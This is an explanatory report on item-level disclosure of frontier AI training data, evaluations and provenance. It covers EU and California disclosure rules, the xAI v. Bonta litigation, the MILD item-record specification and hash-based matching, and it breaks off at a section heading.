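# Item-level disclosure of training data, evaluation results and provenance for frontier AI models

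## What is disclosed, in what detail and to whom

Item-level disclosure means giving outsiders a separate record for each document in an AI model's training data, each question in its tests, and each dataset or earlier model that the developer built on. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, mostly describe their training data by category in a few paragraphs and report test results only as averages. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model trained on 45 trillion tokens (small pieces of text, images and sound). The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in its training data documentation.

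### How a model is made, and what records this leaves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build and release general-purpose AI models. A developer first collects raw data, much of it from the web, and cleans it, which includes filtering out harmful content and deleting duplicates. The developer then pretrains the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training prepares for particular uses. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct sum. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results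 meet their specification. They then combine the model with other software, such as filters, web access and a chat window, release it and keep updating it. The report adds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers carry out these steps for most of the advanced models.

The work leaves records of three kinds, and for each there is a coarse way and a fine way to disclose them.

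A training item is one document, image or song used to train the model. OpenAI's public summary of its training data mentions publicly available data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, but lists no individual works. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the summary as an example of vague disclosure. *MILD*, a specification for "minimal item-level documentation" that its drafters sent to NIST, the US standards institute, would give every book, article, photo or artwork its own entry with up to eleven fields. The entry for a news photograph would include the caption, the photographer, the file's size and type, the page where the developer found it, the time of retrieval and the legal basis for collecting it. It would also include a content hash, a short code computed from the file, so that the photographer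 could recognise a copy without the developer having to show the picture.

An evaluation item is one question or task in a test. One item in bAbI, a set of small reasoning puzzles, includes the statements that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. An average score gives the share of a thousand such puzzles that a model solved. The item-level record for this puzzle would hold its text, the test conditions, the model's reply and the score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, calls for evaluators to publish roughly this information. A reader can then see that a model answered "wolf" instead of "mouse" and start to ask why. Every test run produces this information, but evaluators routinely discard it once they have the average. When the item is a long task instead of a question, the reply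 is a transcript, the full log of the model's messages, actions and tool calls.

A provenance record shows which datasets, earlier models, code and steps produced a model. Its entries usually cover something larger than a single document. Instella-MoE, an open model with 16 billion parameters, comes with a saved copy from each major stage: pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) adds the training settings and data mixtures. An outsider can therefore trace the model's development from one saved copy to the next. A phrase like "fine-tuned from our base model" would give them almost nothing to trace. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes also recording human decisions, such as who approved a large training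 run and which data sources got a waiver.

Developers combine hundreds of datasets into larger collections, and Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, report that information about the original sources is often lost in the process because there is no standard structure for recording it. Good documentation of one model also does not automatically carry over to models derived from it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of openness in published models, told its annotators to judge a derived model only by the data added to it, so an adaptation of a well-documented model is labelled "not disclosed" if its developer mentions no new data.

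The related term "asset-level disclosure" has a settled meaning in US securities law, where it refers to loan-by-loan reporting. Issuers of mortgage-backed securities once only had to describe the pool of loans in aggregate. Under rules adopted in 2014, they must report up to 270 data points on each mortgage in a registered offering, according to a concept release by the US markets regulator, the SEC (2025). The pool is comparable to a training set, and each loan to a document in it.

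### Levels of detail

The detail a reader needs depends on what they want to find out. Shen and colleagues at Stanford sorted disclosures about training data by what the developer provides.

At level 1, outsiders get descriptions. Level 1a, dataset information, covers the amount of data, its sources, whether it includes personal, copyrighted or synthetic material, and how the developer processed it. Level 1b, supply-chain information, covers how the data reached the developer, including vendors, contracts, licences, consent, and the pay of the people who labelled it.

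At level 2, outsiders get some form of access to the training data. Under level 2a, membership access, a person can submit a document and learn whether it is in the data. Under level 2b, subset access, outsiders can access part of the data, such as a sample, or the prompts the developer used to generate synthetic text. Under level 2c, they can access all of the data.

Shen and colleagues then asked what minimum disclosure would serve each purpose that people give for data transparency.

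| What someone wants to establish | Least disclosure that serves it |
|---|---|
| Whether the training data contain personal information at all | 1a and 1b |
| Whether their own name or likeness is in the data | 2a |
| Whether the developer took steps to ensure data quality | 1a and 1b |
| Whether the data represent a given population | 2b or 2c |
| Whether the developer complied with copyright and licensing law | 1b |
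| Whether the developer trained on a particular copyrighted work | 2a |
| Whether the developer tried to keep test questions out of the training data | 1a |
| Whether particular test questions are in there all the same | 2a |
| Whether data workers received fair pay | 1b |

The questions that call for level 2a are all about a particular item, such as a person's name, a novel or an exam question. Even an honest description cannot answer them. Shen and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, no policy mandated disclosure at this level.

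The scheme covers only training data, not the release of evaluation results or a model's lineage. It also has no level for a catalogue that lists items without their content, such as the one *MILD* proposes. Such a catalogue would go beyond 2a because people could browse and count the items as well as check whether a given item was included, but it would not disclose the works themselves.

Some developers already disclose at the highest level of the scale, though these are projects that set out to be open. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) offers every training dataset for download, with versions and licences. *OPEN-1B* (2026) comes with its full pretraining data and every intermediate saved copy of the model, so that an outsider can rerun any step of the training. Other developers disclose some data in more detail than the rest. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026)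 gives exact token counts for every source used to train Soofi S. Most of the data is openly available, but for one commercially licensed corpus the developers release only aggregate statistics. The meaning of "open" is also disputed. The Open Source Initiative's definition allows training data that a developer documents but cannot share, while stricter European proposals would require that every token be free to redistribute.

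The level of detail in a disclosure is separate from who can see it. OpenAI gives the public a short summary, at level 1, while in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* a US district court allowed data owners to inspect training data for unauthorised use of their works. Possible audiences include the general public, rightholders, researchers, regulators, auditors and court experts, and a record that is harmless to show one audience may be damaging to show another. Published exam questions can also end up in the next model's training data, which makes later scores misleading (contamination). For that reason, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* accepts held-out questions, verified access and release after an embargo.

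### What counts as one item

An item is the smallest unit that gets its own record. The unit is clear enough for a photo or a book, but much modern training data does not come in such units.

Duplicates are the mildest problem. The web holds many copies of a popular text, and removing duplicates may leave only one, which may not be the copy on the author's own site. An author who searches a catalogue by web address could then miss the text. Developers also train on some sources several times, which a bare list of items would not show. The Soofi S team publishes an "epoch multiplier" for each source, which gives the number of passes through it.

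Excerpts make it harder to say whether a work is in the training data. A novel may be missing as a file but still be there in pieces, in reviews and study guides that quote it. Whether it counts as included depends on whether the record tracks datasets, documents, paragraphs or exact sequences of words. Shen and colleagues call membership "an inherently fuzzy concept" and note that records at the level of word sequences could require very large lookup tables.

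Text that a person or program has altered is also hard to match to its source. Part of the German data for Soofi S, for example, is machine-translated. A cryptographic hash changes entirely when one character of the file changes, so the hash of a trimmed or translated article won't match that of the publisher's original. An inspector can search for shared sequences of words instead, but this misses paraphrases, so a developer could use the substance of a work and still pass the inspection. The search may also miss works that a model can reproduce. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models pieced a text together from fragments, although the training data contained none of its original word sequences.

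Synthetic text has no outside author to notify and no web page of origin. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". An outsider would probably learn more from the teacher's name and the prompts than from a list of every output, and both belong in a provenance record. *MILD* requires entries for third-party content but makes first-party content optional, so a developer could plausibly class its own model's output as first-party and leave it out.

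Items are hardest to define in reinforcement learning, because there may be no document to record. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model as a coding agent across about 120,000 environments. For some of the tasks, it lists the components as a query, a Dockerfile (instructions for setting up a small computer in which the model works) and test cases that check the result. The model learns from text it generates during training as it attempts the tasks. A record could cover each environment, each task or each attempt, and the number of items varies enormously with that choice. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) describes 557 environments, each with a database, tools, programs that check the work, and 60 tasks, which gives 557 items if each environment is counted or 33,420 if each task is.

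Test items can also be variants of one another. WebArena, a test of web navigation, has 812 tasks made from 241 templates. ScienceWorld has 30 types of task and 7,207 variations on them, half of which are for training and a quarter for testing, according to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026). That split is public, so it need not mislead anyone. But if a developer trained on close variants of a test's tasks without saying so, a list of exact items would show no overlap. The same environment can also serve for training in one project and testing in another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, lists SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks, as "eval-only" because anyone who uses it for evaluation must not train on it. A useful record of an environment would therefore have to include its role and template as well as its content.

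Item-level records are still possible, but a rule that demands only "a list of all items" leaves the developer to decide what the list contains.

### Five views and three questions

Opinion on what developers should disclose falls roughly into five camps. The first holds that public summaries are enough and that finer detail would give away trade secrets. In California, such objections helped to turn a required "description" of datasets into a "high-level summary". *MILD* represents a second camp, which wants training data listed item by item. A third, made up of researchers who study measurement, wants evaluation results released item by item and says less about training data. A fourth wants developers to record provenance while they build the model. The fifth would keep the details confidential and open them only to vetted parties such as regulators, auditors and court experts. These camps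 can overlap, and many people do not fit neatly into any of them.

Much of the disagreement is about three factual questions: whether outsiders can check that a disclosure is true and complete, whether item-level records reveal risks that summaries and averages hide, and whether disclosure changes how developers behave.

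## The view that public summaries are enough

The EU and California both require developers to publish a description of their training data, but not a list of the works in it. People who think public summaries are enough would require nothing more. Some of them support disclosure laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a US nonprofit, defends California's law in its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) as the equivalent of an ingredient label, and counts it in the law's favour that developers don't have to produce the datasets. Others accept a summary reluctantly. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, is in court because it thinks even California's summary goes too far.

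### The case against finer detail

The main argument is about trade secrets, and xAI makes it at length in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A model's quality depends on its data, so developers spend heavily on finding good sources, especially ones their competitors don't use. A competitor who reads about such a source can collect the same data without paying for the search. xAI argues that consumers gain little from disclosure because they care about how a model performs, not about the technical details of its datasets.

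This argument gets stronger as the records get more detailed. A competitor learns almost nothing from the phrase "publicly available web data", but a full list of items would show how much code, fiction and mathematics the developer used. By comparing the list with a public copy of the web, the competitor could also see which pages the developer discarded and work out much of its filtering method. Courts already treat the data as sensitive. In its complaint, xAI cites orders in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity that allowed only the lawyers to see training data, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*.

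Another objection is the size of the data. If the average item in Inkling's 45 trillion tokens had 1,000 tokens, a list would have 45 billion entries, and someone reading one entry a second without stopping would need about 1,400 years to finish it. That is a good reason not to print a catalogue, but a much weaker reason not to answer queries about single works, because computers routinely search lists of this size and a photographer who wants to know about one picture doesn't need to read the rest.

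Copyright status is harder to report for each item, because copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text or takes a photo, and no complete register shows who owns what. One web page may contain a quoted poem, a licensed photo and a reader's comment, each with a different owner. A developer can truthfully state that its data include copyrighted works, but it would have to guess at the legal position of many individual items. This is a serious objection to one field that *MILD* proposes, the legal basis for collecting each item. Dropping that field would avoid most of the problem.

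Publishing an itemised list also increases the risk of lawsuits. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each registered work that a defendant wilfully infringed, so the size of a claim depends partly on how many works the plaintiffs can name, and the list would identify them. Whether training on copyrighted works is lawful remains disputed, and a developer that believes it acted lawfully could still face years of litigation over a list it published in good faith. This risk explains why developers prefer summaries, but it gives lawmakers little reason to prefer them, because if the training was unlawful, the owners of the works have a fair claim to know about it.

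The last argument is that paperwork burdens small firms most because they have fewer lawyers and engineers to spare for it. California's law has no exemption for small companies, and the EU's relaxes one requirement for them, the list of websites.

### What the EU requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The recitals, which explain the purpose of the act, say that the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and should take into account the need to protect trade secrets. In July 2025 the European Commission published the template that providers must fill in.

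| Part of the template | What the developer has to publish |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | The provider, the model and any earlier model it builds on; the date of its EU release; the types of content, languages and latest collection date; a size band for each type of data |
| 2.1 Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a general description of the others |
| 2.2 Private datasets from third parties | Whether the developer licensed data from rightholders; for other private datasets, their names if these are already public, or else a general description |
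| 2.3 Data crawled from the web | The names of the crawlers, their purpose and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of sites and the top domains |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the developer trained on data from users of its models or other services, with a description |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Whether the developer trained on the output of other models, and which ones if they are on the market |
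| 2.6 Other sources | A description of anything that fits nowhere else |
| 3. Data processing | The steps the developer took to respect opt-outs by rightholders and to remove illegal content |

The size bands are very wide. The three text bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. A model at the top of the middle band could have 10,000 times as much training text as one at the bottom. The image bands divide at 1 million and 1 billion images, and the audio and video bands at 10,000 and 1 million hours. Competitors and the public would learn very little from these bands.

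The rules on names are more demanding. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data the developer used for that type of content. A crawler is a program that visits websites and copies their pages, and its name matters because site owners use that name to block it. Developers also have to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies have to list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

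A newspaper with a large archive would probably find its address on such a list, but an illustrator with forty drawings on a personal site probably wouldn't, because a ranking by volume favours big sites. Neither would learn which articles or drawings the developer kept after filtering. The list of domains is still the closest the template comes to naming individual sources on the web, and much of the template's value to rightholders depends on it.

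The duty began on 2 August 2025. A developer that releases a new model in the EU after that date must publish the summary by release, while developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask for further information in confidence.

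### What California requires

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. Developers must post "a high-level summary of the datasets" on their website, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute.

The summary must cover twelve topics. The developer gives the sources or owners of the datasets, how they serve the system's purpose, and the number and types of data points they contain. It says whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or aggregate information about consumers. The remaining topics are cleaning and processing, the period of collection, the dates of first use and the use of synthetic data. For datasets that keep changing, the developer may give the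 number of data points as a range or an estimate.

This law defines "training" unusually broadly to include testing, validating and fine-tuning, as the text in ETO's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* shows. A developer therefore has to describe its test data too, but doesn't have to publish test questions or results.

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, it called for a description of each dataset, including sample values for each category of data. A few sample values would not have listed every item, but they would have shown outsiders what the data looked like. A summary of "the datasets" lets a developer describe hundreds of them together. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that OpenAI's summary describes the datasets for all its systems at once. OpenAI's summary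 gives 2018 as the approximate year when collection began.

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law. The statute also doesn't define "high-level", and the attorney general had issued no guidance on it as of January 2026, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

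### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it published a short disclosure which, it said, revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against anyone while the case went on.

xAI first claims that the law takes its property. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government can't take private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property. Whether a disclosure law takes that property depends largely on whether the owner could reasonably expect secrecy under the law at the time. xAI has a point here, since AB 2013 also covers models released before the law existed. xAI also cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a 2002 case in which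 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredient lists of tobacco brands. LASST's comparison with an ingredient label therefore helps California less than it seems to.

District Judge Jesus Bernal rejected the request on 4 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had written about the AI industry in general and not about itself. The company hadn't claimed that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and it had admitted that many companies' datasets overlap.

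Before the ruling, Sokhansanj noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their disclosures without going to court. This weakens xAI's claim that compliance would destroy its secrets. But he describes both disclosures as general, especially OpenAI's. Their experience shows that publishing a vague summary does a developer little harm, but we can't infer from it how much harm a detailed one would do.

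The second claim, about free speech, matters more for other disclosure laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and US courts apply tests of different strictness. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and a rule that fits it tightly. Intermediate scrutiny, a common test for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a rule that directly advances it and goes no further than necessary. The *Zauderer* test, named after a court case, is more lenient still and covers purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product. LASST argues for the *Zauderer* test, and the Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), also wants a relaxed standard.

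Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny because he considered the summaries commercial speech, since they help people decide whether to use one AI model or another. He found it hard to believe xAI's argument that no consumer could use such information. But it wasn't yet clear from the record whether the state could reach its goal with a narrower rule. He therefore saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, though a preliminary injunction requires more than a possibility.

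xAI's third claim is that the law is too vague to follow, since it leaves terms such as "dataset" and "data point" undefined. Bernal observed that xAI used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He had a good answer for that term, but "data point" is harder. A developer could count tokens, documents or whole conversations, and two honest developers could report numbers that differ a thousandfold for the same data.

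xAI appealed, and three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. They appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions of their court that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. As of 28 November the court had published no decision, Popular AI reports. The district court has paused its proceedings in the meantime, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

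The climate ruling, issued nine days before the hearing, was split. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that companies must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court blocked the rules on emissions elsewhere in the supply chain and on climate-related financial risk, as likely violations of the First Amendment. Requiring a developer to describe its own crawling looks more like the rules that survived, while requiring it to describe data from vendors could be closer to the rules the court blocked. Nobody can be sure how far the judges will take the comparison.

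Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the court hearing xAI's appeal applies strict scrutiny to AB 2013 and finds that the law fails it. A win for California would settle less, because the appeal is only about temporary relief and the state defends the law partly on the ground that it calls for high-level descriptions. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. A law that required a public list of every item would raise that question much more strongly, and developers could far more easily name a secret they stood to lose.

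### What developers have published

Public summaries can be enough only if they at least contain what the rules require. Developers were becoming less open before either law had much force. Companies averaged 40 points out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The index's data indicators cover public datasets, crawling, licensed material, user data, synthetic data and processing, and whether outsiders can access or rebuild the data. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

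In March 2026, seven months after the EU duty began, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI that followed the template (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). Of the five summaries they reviewed from other developers, the one for Apertus, the open Swiss model, got straight A's, and only the one for Microsoft's Phi failed.

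The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has since used their method to grade many more summaries. When enforcement began in August, it had found 39 and graded 38. It thought another 20 models should have had one. Most of the graded summaries got a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

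The summaries were hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. The summaries also often left out information the template explicitly requires. No provider had named the websites it crawled, so there was no list of top domains, which rightholders depend on most. Some providers, including Mistral, didn't identify their crawlers. Reddit had sued Anthropic over the alleged scraping of users' comments, but AIAL found nothing in Anthropic's summary about the domains Anthropic had scraped.

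Some of the wording was also noncommittal. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. Google covered whole model families with a single document, even where the models' training differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral did better, publishing separate summaries for models in the same family.

The least excusable omission concerns Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The archive is released in dated versions, and most providers named it without saying which version they had used. If they had, a publisher could look up which of its pages were in that version. The publisher would learn only what the developer started from, since the developer may have filtered out many of those pages afterwards. Still, one short label in a summary can identify a public record of billions of pages. The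 version is also hard to call much of a trade secret, because the archive is open to everyone and many companies use it.

Many more summaries have appeared since. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, and AIAL had graded 64 of them. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer whose summary AIAL could find, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek now have summaries too. The total somewhat overstates how widely developers have adopted summaries, because 12 of the 16 ungraded ones are Microsoft's, mostly for its Phi models. Some of those models are old enough that their summaries weren't due until August 2027.

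The grades have hardly changed. For transparency, six of the 64 summaries have an A or A+, nine have a B or B+, 46 have a C or C+, and three have a D or D+. For usefulness, 27 have a D+ or worse, including every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic. AIAL also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but don't have one, including 14 from Google. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary was missing in August and still is.

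These are the judgments of one research group that campaigns for better summaries, and the AI Office may read the rules differently. The list of missing models is explicitly preliminary. It depends, for instance, on whether GPT-5.6 Sol is a separate model or a version of GPT-5.6 Luna, which has a summary. IBM is at the top of the Stanford index, yet four of its Granite models are on AIAL's missing list. A developer can evidently publish a lot about its data and still not provide the document that the law requires.

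The best grades went mostly to small teams. Pleias, Apertus, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha all have an A or better for transparency, and the pre-1.5 version of Apertus also has an A+ for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that if small teams can write a good summary without being overburdened, well-funded companies can too. That seems right about the effort of writing one, and it weakens the argument about small firms. It doesn't answer the argument about trade secrets, because Apertus already offers all its training datasets for download, so an honest summary reveals nothing new to its competitors.

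Defenders of summaries can fairly reply that the bad grades show poor compliance, not a flaw in the idea. Enforcement in the EU is only a few months old, so properly enforced summaries have barely been tested. AIAL, citing the news site Euractiv, notes that the AI Office is investigating whether developers comply. Fines could get developers to release lists of domains that they haven't released on request.

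Better enforcement would still leave some questions unanswered. In a brief in the xAI case, AI researchers and two organisations warn that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and contamination, as MLex reports in *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Readers could learn from a complete summary whether the developer looked for such things, but not whether a particular person's medical record was in the data. Popular AI writes that an illustrator who wants to know whether a drawing was used may find a dataset to check and a collection period in California's summaries. That helps if the dataset is public and the developer has named the version. If the developer bought the data privately or scraped it with its own crawler, the illustrator has nothing to search.

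## The view that training data should be listed item by item

People who want training data listed item by item argue that a right over a work, or over one's own personal data, is of little use to someone who can't find out when the work or data is used. If an illustrator never learns that a developer trained on her drawings, she can't ask for payment, object or sue. The argument holds even where training on copyrighted works is lawful. EU law, for example, lets owners opt out of most commercial data mining, but an owner can't look inside a training set to see whether the developer respected the opt-out.

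*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) examines 40 laws, court rulings and policy documents from 2019 to 2026, mostly from the EU and the US. None of them creates a general duty to acknowledge to authors that a developer trained on their work. Kochetkov points out that developers and data suppliers hold the evidence, rather than the authors who hold the rights.

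US case law adds a reason to record where each copy came from. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, as Kochetkov summarises it, a district court held in 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Two developers could therefore train on the same novel and be in different legal positions because one bought it and the other took it from a pirate site, a difference that a list of titles alone wouldn't show.

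Privacy advocates make a similar case. Californians have a legal right to know what personal information a company has collected about them, and *MILD* argues that they can't exercise that right unless developers disclose such information item by item. It also argues that regulators need a code for each item to detect images of child abuse. The findings about LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, are directly relevant to that claim.

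### What a MILD record contains

*MILD* is the most concrete specification for such a list. Its drafters accept that publishing a whole collection would give competitors a free dataset, so they ask developers for the properties of each item instead of the item itself. The table explains the eleven fields, and its right-hand column shows a sample record with an invented drawing, artist and codes. A real record would give the addresses and codes in full.

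| Field | What it holds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| item_title | Name, title or caption | *Heron at Low Tide* |
| item_size | Size of the file in bytes | 2,418,306 |
| item_copyright | Author or other rights information | Marta Olin, all rights reserved |
| content_type | Type of file | image/jpeg |
| content_code | A standard code for the content, such as ISCC | KECX7…Q2 |
| content_checksum | A cryptographic hash of the file, such as SHA-256 | 5d0e…a91c |
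| source_domain | Domain or company that licensed the item | Empty, as the developer had no licence |
| source_url | The page where the developer found the item, if public | Address of the "Sketchbook" page on Olin's site |
| source_cdn | The domain that hosted the file, if public | Domain of the site's image host |
| access_time | Time at which the developer retrieved the item | 14 March 2025, 09:26:51 UTC |
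| access_basis | A short code for the legal basis | TDM, for the EU's text and data mining exception |

The two codes let a computer find the drawing. Olin could then use the address and the time to check her server's logs for a crawler that visited at 09:26 that morning, and to see whether her site had an opt-out in place on that date. If the developer had licensed the drawing, the record would instead show the source of the licence and any attribution it required.

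The legal basis is the least developed field because *MILD* supplies no list of codes for it, so a developer could write "fair use" for everything it scraped. *MILD* also has no field for the training stage that used an item or for the number of passes through it.

*MILD* lets developers leave out first-party content. This is reasonable for a company that has paid experts to write thousands of mathematics problems, because the problems are valuable and no outside author needs to know they were used. But the specification doesn't define "first-party", so a company that owns a social network might count its users' posts as first-party because they are on its servers. Limiting the exemption to material that the developer's staff or contractors wrote for it would protect the same investment and make it much harder to exempt users' posts.

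### How a work is matched to a record

SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Olin would run a free program on her file and look up the resulting number in the list. A match would be close to proof that her exact file is on the list, because even among 45 billion items, roughly the size of Inkling's data, the probability that any two different files share a number by accident is about 1 in 10<sup>56</sup>.

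Olin can conclude much less if there is no match. She has the original, but the copy on the web may be smaller, and many sites compress pictures when people upload them, so each version has a different code. Text is even harder to match, because a developer usually strips the menus and advertisements from a web page, while the publisher has the article in its own database with different formatting. Their codes will match only if the developer explains exactly how it extracted the text and the publisher repeats the procedure.

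A similarity-preserving code tolerates such changes because it gives similar items similar codes. The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an ISO standard since 2024, combines several codes, some of which work this way. For text, ISCC software removes differences in case, spacing and punctuation, then cuts the text into short overlapping runs of characters. It hashes each run and condenses the hashes into a code, typically of 64 bits. Two texts that share most of their runs get codes that agree in most bits. For a picture, the software shrinks it to a small grey image and encodes the broad pattern of light and dark, which resizing barely affects.

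Someone then has to decide how many bits may differ before two items no longer count as a match. If the codes of unrelated items behaved like random 64-bit numbers, the probability that two of them differ in at most *d* bits would be

P(*d*) = [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,*d*)] / 2<sup>64</sup>

where C(64,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 64. For *d* = 4 this is about 3.7 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. A search through 45 billion items would then produce a false match about once in 600 searches. For *d* = 8 it is about 2.8 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, and every search would return about 12 false matches on average. A tolerance of eight bits finds more edited copies, but somebody has to sort through the results.

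Real codes would do worse than this, because unrelated items often have features in common. Many web pages share a template, and many photographs have a bright sky above dark ground. Longer codes reduce the problem. A searcher can also check the candidates by title and address, but the list doesn't contain the works themselves, so if a page has since disappeared, only the developer can confirm whether the match is real.

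Neither method would find two paragraphs of a novel quoted in a long review, because each code describes a whole item. Finding them requires searching the text itself.

### How large the list would be

The objection from scale is easiest to judge with numbers. A *MILD* record for each of the same 45 billion items might need 80 bytes for the title, 50 for the rights information, 100 for the page address, 40 for the two domains, 64 for the two codes and 20 for everything else. That makes 354 bytes per record, or about 400 with overhead.

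45 billion × 400 bytes = 18 terabytes

The whole list would fit on one large hard drive. If the corpus were all text, at roughly four bytes per token, it would take up 180 terabytes, ten times as much as the list. The list's SHA-256 codes alone would take up 1.4 terabytes. The size of the list depends mostly on the size of each item. At 200 tokens per item instead of 1,000, the list would grow to 90 terabytes, and storing it would still be a small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

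Storage is therefore a poor reason to refuse, but the difficulty of collecting the information is a better one. National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), a commentary on a US proposal for published records of training data, warns that it would require documentation "that many organizations do not currently maintain". A developer that discarded page addresses while cleaning its data three years ago may be unable to restore them, and developers often reuse old datasets in new models. A law could exempt data collected before a certain date. For new data, the burden is lighter than it sounds, because Common Crawl already supplies the address and retrieval time of every page.

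### What searchable corpora show

Item-level lists with billions of entries exist. LAION-5B was published as a list of more than five billion links to images, each with its caption. Spawning, a company that makes tools for artists, built a search page for the list called Have I Been Trained?, where artists could look for their work by name or by uploading a picture.

Search is feasible for text as well. Infini-gram, a search engine for training data, covers 5 trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the index, keeps the half where the phrase would be, and repeats, which takes about 43 steps for 5 trillion positions. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes in total. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, uses this method for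 the institute's open OLMo models. A user can select a passage in a model's answer and, within seconds, see training documents that contain the same words.

These tools can find the quoted paragraphs that whole-item codes miss, but they depend on somebody making the data available. In a survey of UK novelists by the Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett, 59% said they knew their work had been used for training without permission or payment, according to News Anyway. Developers hadn't sent them lists, and some of these novelists probably found their titles in collections of pirated books, such as Books3, that outsiders had made searchable.

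Some differences between proprietary and open corpora have little to do with computing. An open project chooses data it believes it may redistribute, while a commercial developer also holds archives licensed under confidential contracts and its users' conversations. Anyone can download an open corpus and repeat a search, but someone told "no match" by a private company has to trust that answer unless there is proof that the list is complete.

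A developer could keep the list private and only answer queries about single works, but this would only partly protect trade secrets. By testing 1,000 random pages from one website, a competitor could estimate the share that the developer used to within about three percentage points. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would stop the competitor from copying the whole list, because checking 45 billion pages would take more than 100,000 years, but it could still sample a different website each day. To prevent this, the developer could require people to show some connection to the works they ask about. An illustrator could then still check her forty drawings, but the rule would shut out researchers who want to study the data as a whole.

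### Changing rights and personal data

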